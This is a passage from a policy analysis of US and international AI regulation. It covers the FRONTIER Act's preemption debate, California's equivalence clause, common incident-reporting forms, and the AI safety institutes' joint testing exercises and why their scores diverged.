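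Critics also worry that a weak national rule would keep states from setting stricter ones. Sacha Haworth, who runs the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project, said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill partly addresses this by keeping state laws on those subjects, with some limits where they regulate how developers build models. But states still couldn't go further than the federal rules on frontier safety. The Under Secretary would have to review the framework rules every year, which would help only if that official wanted to strengthen them.

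Some groups that disliked the June draft prefer the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is less favorable.

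If Congress matched the strongest existing state protections, as Butler wants, the choice between a floor and a ceiling would matter less at first, because no existing state law would be stricter than the federal one. The dispute would mostly be about laws that states haven't written yet. Schruers would still want a ceiling, because a floor wouldn't guarantee one standard for all 50 states.

### What a developer would save, and what would remain

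Section 9(b) binds states and their political subdivisions but has no effect on the EU AI Act or any other foreign law. In the earlier example of the attack on a Spanish power company, the developer would still need one investigation, but it would report to two offices instead of five. It would have two days to report to the AI Office and 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department.

A very large developer might pay more under the bill. On the deliberately high assumptions used earlier, replacing three sets of state reports with one would save about $2.2 million a year. But if a licensed verifier charged $5 million, the same amount those assumptions allow for an audit, the yearly total would rise from $14.0 million to $16.8 million. The verifier might, however, find dangers that a compliance audit would miss.

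The bill also would not settle the most serious potential conflict, between a US order that bars foreigners from accessing a model and a European demand to test it. An emergency order could still restrict access for particular "categories of persons". The bill would make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could give a different reason and use export controls again. The bill also repeats a gap in the state laws by letting developers redact published documents to comply with federal or state law but not to comply with foreign law.

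### Whether Congress will pass it

The bill has made little progress. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and referral to two House committees. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

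Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, her changes would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes a June op-ed in which the two sponsors argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

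They may still need each other, because 56 senators can't end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. President Trump wants a light national standard, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. Trump would find it hard to sign a floor that leaves strict state laws in place, and many Democrats would find it hard to support a firm ceiling.

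Butler didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so developers will almost certainly have to comply with all three states' laws before any federal law could relieve them.

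## Could governments accept one another's tests and reports?

Governments could accept one another's incident reports fairly soon, because the contents already overlap and California's law shows how to write the necessary clause. But they aren't ready to accept one another's tests. The national institutes have agreed on methods only for fairly simple tests. When three of them ran the same maths test on the same model in 2024, their first scores differed by more than five percentage points.

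Governments can cut duplication in four ways without adopting one shared law. They can use a common form, so that a developer writes one report for several offices. A government can add an equivalence clause to its law, which treats compliance with someone else's rule as compliance with its own. Several institutes can test a model together. Governments can also agree on mutual recognition, where each accepts tests or audits done under another's rules.

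The first two mostly save paperwork, which is a small burden for a large developer. The other two could save engineers' time and shorten the wait before a launch by weeks, but they require one government to trust another's laboratory.

### A common reporting form

A common form for safety incidents could work like this:

1. The offices that receive reports list everything that any of them asks for.
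2. They put the shared questions in a core section and the rest in annexes.
3. The developer fills in the core once, along with any annexes that apply.
4. It sends the form to each office by the earliest deadline, and each office applies its own legal definitions.

California, New York and Illinois could agree on the core almost immediately because they ask for nearly the same four items. The EU's much longer list would go in an annex.

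The annexes would protect developers. A company that sends its full European report to California tells state officials more than they asked for. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to the law as posted on the legal site Counsel Stack. They must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before doing so, but a cautious company would still rather send them the short version.

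The same provision doesn't mention foreign authorities, so California's office couldn't rely on it to forward a report to Brussels, and the developer would have to file there itself.

Shared incident categories would save developers little work, because a developer already needs to investigate an incident only once. Governments might gain more. From January 2027, California's office must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. If New York, Illinois and the EU used the same categories, officials could combine their figures and notice a type of failure that each had seen only once.

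In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter calling for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber skills and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. A registry would reduce duplicate reporting only if governments accepted an entry in it as a report to them; otherwise, developers would have an additional report to file.

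A common template for test results is harder to write. The institutes agree that a report should describe each test separately, explain the methods and state the main findings in language non-specialists can follow. But the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, says the institutes and the companies they met had not agreed on how flexible a template should be or which details to withhold. Canada's institute later proposed disclosing a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous material, such as cyber datasets. A government deciding whether to rely on the test might need some of that material.

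### Clauses that accept another rule

California's law, SB 53, contains a working example of an equivalence clause. It covers incident reports and has several steps:

1. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
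2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard instead.
3. As long as it meets that standard, California treats it as having met the state's reporting rule.
4. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it has broken California's law.
5. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, the office must withdraw the designation.

The federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California, so a developer could file once, with the federal government. California would then receive less information itself, but it keeps some control because the office "may" designate a federal rule and doesn't have to.

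New York and Illinois can accept a federal incident rule too. If Congress changed the FRONTIER Act to set only a minimum standard and left equally strict state rules in force, the clauses allowing this could still eliminate repeated filings. The bill's incident rules are probably strict enough to qualify in California.

California's clause may work without an act of Congress because it extends to guidance documents. A federal agency could publish a voluntary reporting standard, and California could designate it as an alternative to the state rule. A developer that chose the federal standard would then face state penalties for failing to follow it. This partly answers the objection that voluntary commitments are a poor substitute for law, although a company could still return to the state rule.

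The clause doesn't apply to safety frameworks, transparency reports or summaries of internal risks, and it doesn't apply to foreign rules.

California could extend it to the EU, but the EU Code wouldn't meet the "equivalent or stricter" test for every incident. For example, the Code is stricter than California's rule on attacks on infrastructure but less strict on imminent danger to life. A sensible clause would accept the European report for harms where the Code is at least as strict and keep the state's rule for the others.

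The EU already leaves some room for equivalence. A developer that doesn't follow the Code could use its American safety documents to help show that it complies with the AI Act by other means. Those documents would not be enough alone, because EU rules cover more kinds of harm.

The clause in SB 53 is much narrower than OpenAI's 2025 request to California, which would have covered all the duties the state imposes, and this makes the clause easier to defend. An official can quickly compare two deadlines for reporting incidents, but would struggle to judge whether a voluntary agreement with a federal agency was equivalent to an entire state law.

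### The network of institutes

Most of the practice in joint testing so far comes from the international network launched in San Francisco on November 21, 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and built on a statement governments made at the Seoul summit that May. That statement aimed to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety", according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy had signed it and were potential members, but Kenya became the tenth and last founding member.

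The UK government announced that the group had changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain had become its coordinator. The group dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done. All ten founding members still belonged when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

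The United States remains a member of the network and hosted its December 2025 meeting in San Diego. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

The network has published three joint exercises. The institutes ran them mainly to learn how to test together, so the exercises don't show that institutes can produce a shared safety assessment under the pressure of a launch.

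| Exercise | Led by | What they tested | Problem with comparing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One open-weight model on three public tests | Different software and instructions changed the scores |
| February 2025 | Singapore led the multilingual part | Safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Reviewers interpreted answers differently, even within one language |
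| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | AI agents handling fraud, private data and cyber tasks | AI graders often disagreed with people |

### Why the same test gave different scores

In the first exercise, the three institutes gave Llama 3.1 a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. They all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's institute scored it at 89.9%, Britain's at 94.8% and America's at 96.4%.

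The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to pick out the final number. Once they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The original gap is more worrying because the test was easy and had clear right answers.

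On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 when Britain's institute ran it, 77.5 when Singapore's did and 82.7 when the American one did. The score combines two measures of accuracy. The institutes had deliberately chosen different instructions, and the Americans had worked hardest to get the model's best performance. If a law had set a danger threshold of 80 on such a test, the model would have crossed it in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore, and each government could have defended its result.

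Similarly, reviewers in the second exercise had detailed grading guides that still left room for interpretation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* stresses the need to standardise the criteria in advance. It also recommends that institutes run joint tests on common infrastructure.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan a task and use software tools to complete it. In the part on fraud and private data, two other models graded whether the agent had behaved safely. Their grades differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for the other, and in most languages the grades were too lenient, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. A government that received only the automated grades would often have thought an agent safer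 than human reviewers did.

The choice of test mattered too. The two agents' best pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, while the best rates in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%. The models and tasks differed, so these rates are not directly comparable. Still, a government that accepted a foreign test of a chatbot might learn little about how the same model behaves as an agent.

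The cyber part went better because the three testing bodies started with the same two public sets of tasks, ten attempts at each task and the same limit on text per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time. But the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

### How joint testing could save work

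The third exercise also shows how institutes could divide the work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and private data. Singapore ran the main tests, France and Kenya contributed tasks, and participants translated material and checked the graders' decisions in their own languages. France and Korea ran their own variations.

If institutes tested an unreleased model in this way, the developer could deal mostly with one host, setting up one main connection and answering one set of technical questions. The other institutes would work from the records of what the model did. This would save the developer much more work than the joint American and British tests of 2024, in which each institute ran its own tests.

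However, the arrangement would leave the other institutes dependent on the host. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the published reports, the lead institute ran them. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented role in running a model.

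The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. But an institute that never runs a model will find it hard to check the host's work, or to repeat a test if the host loses interest. Adan and colleagues recommend letting every participant access the model directly and lead at least one part of the exercise. This would bring back some of the work for developers, because each institute would again need its own access.

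American participation is also uncertain. The United States helped lead the first exercise but took no part in the third. The report on the second, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), doesn't list the United States as a participant, although Adan and colleagues count it as one. They found no published exercise after July 2025. A joint programme for frontier models would be much less useful without the US government, which has testing agreements with most of their developers.

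### What mutual recognition would need

Joint testing still involves several institutes. Under mutual recognition, one institute would test the model, and other governments would treat the result as their own. Before agreeing, a government would want to know that the method was sound and the laboratory competent. It would also need to see the results and have a rule that the test could satisfy.

| Condition | How far AI testing has got |
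|---|---|
| Agreed methods | Shared guidance on automated tests, but not on most of the harder ones |
| Inspected laboratories | No known international scheme for the institutes |
| Results that other governments can use | General principles, but no agreed template |
| A legal duty that the test can satisfy | In the EU, but not in Britain or under US federal law |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance on methods in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, most methods specific to agents, expert assessments, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. But governments rely on these kinds of work when they test a frontier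 model for biological or cyber risks. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

Even within its limits, the guidance doesn't guarantee identical scores. It says testers should always grade answers by the same criteria, but may adapt their instructions to each model when they want to see its best performance. This is reasonable because poor instructions can hide a dangerous skill. But it also means a government can't accept a score from abroad without knowing how hard the other institute tried to get the model's best performance.

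UK AISI said in its account of its first year that the science was too new for an outside test to certify a model as safe. The methods have improved since, but the gaps in the 2026 guidance suggest that much of this caution still applies.

Safety testing in Britain is voluntary, so there is no legally required test that an American result could replace.

In Europe, by contrast, the Code commits its signatories to outside evaluation in most cases. The Commission could announce that it would accept tests by UK AISI or CAISI that met the Code's standards. According to the network's guidance, the Code requires model evaluations to be valid, relevant to real conditions and reproducible. The Commission could hold other institutes to the same standards and still use its own power to demand access if a result looked doubtful.

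Governments may find it easier to accept one another's audits than one another's tests. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own safety framework doesn't need secret knowledge of weapons, and state and federal auditors would examine the same company records. The Illinois audit and the one in the FRONTIER Act cover almost the same thing. If both became law, a single audit could probably support both reports, provided each government accepted the other's rules on who may be an auditor.

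Governments would have to agree on common qualifications for verifiers while the profession is still new, because agreement would be harder once each government has built its own system. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have already enacted versions of the independent verifier model in the federal bill. If each government licenses its own verifiers, developers could end up paying several firms to make the same judgement.

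### The case against relying on one tester

Some repetition is useful because testers know different things. In the first joint exercise, the American institute tested the model in fourteen languages, and the model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the institute had given it worked examples only in English, and members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. In the third exercise, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, which an institute without speakers of those languages could easily have missed.

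Governments also hold secrets that neither companies nor other governments can see. CEPA makes this point about national security information, and it is a strong reason for at least some separate tests. Britain can't use an American report to evaluate a model against a threat that only British intelligence knows about. The reverse is also true. A recognised test might also have to leave out its most important evidence.

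There is also a political objection. If every country accepted CAISI's results, the only government check on most leading models would come from the country that profits most from them. In 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, which shows why allies might not want to depend completely on US testing. Foreign testers can have their own motives, such as helping a domestic competitor, but they are unlikely to share the US government's.

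Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

The maths exercise is the best evidence for running a second test. If Singapore alone had tested Llama, it would have reported a score of 89.9%, with no sign that anything was wrong. The institutes found the cause only because they had three scores to compare. A similar mistake in a test of biological skills could make a dangerous model look safe.

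Having several sets of questions also helps. In October 2026, the testing company Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry test developed with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale executive Max Fenkell said that governments need their own tests because models learn the ones that circulate widely. Scale sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this argument, but the risk of leaks from a shared library also supports it.

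### How much shared testing can preserve

Most of these benefits come from having different people, questions and software, which doesn't always require a separate connection to the model. One host could run tasks from several institutes, and specialists elsewhere could read the records. In the cyber part of the third exercise, three bodies ran the tests and five studied the transcripts. A group like that could catch a grading error without asking the developer for anything more.

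Standardisation makes results easier to compare, but institutes that share software are also more likely to make the same error and less likely to catch it. They should therefore agree on how to grade answers and report results, while keeping some questions private and using at least two independent sets of tools. In the first exercise they used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

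A second institute could also repeat only part of the work. It might rerun a random tenth of the host's tests, plus any whose results came close to a danger threshold, and ask for a full test if its scores differed too much from the host's. If the main test took three weeks, the partial one might fit into the last few days of that period. It would take some of the developer's time, but much less than a second three-week test.

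Classified tests would have to stay separate, as would some tests by governments that don't trust the host. If a dozen institutes wanted to test a developer's models, it might work for two to run full tests side by side while the other ten contributed questions and read the records. Those ten would need a firm promise that they would receive the findings. Otherwise, a government might give up its own test to spare the developer, and American security rules could then keep it from seeing the shared test's findings.
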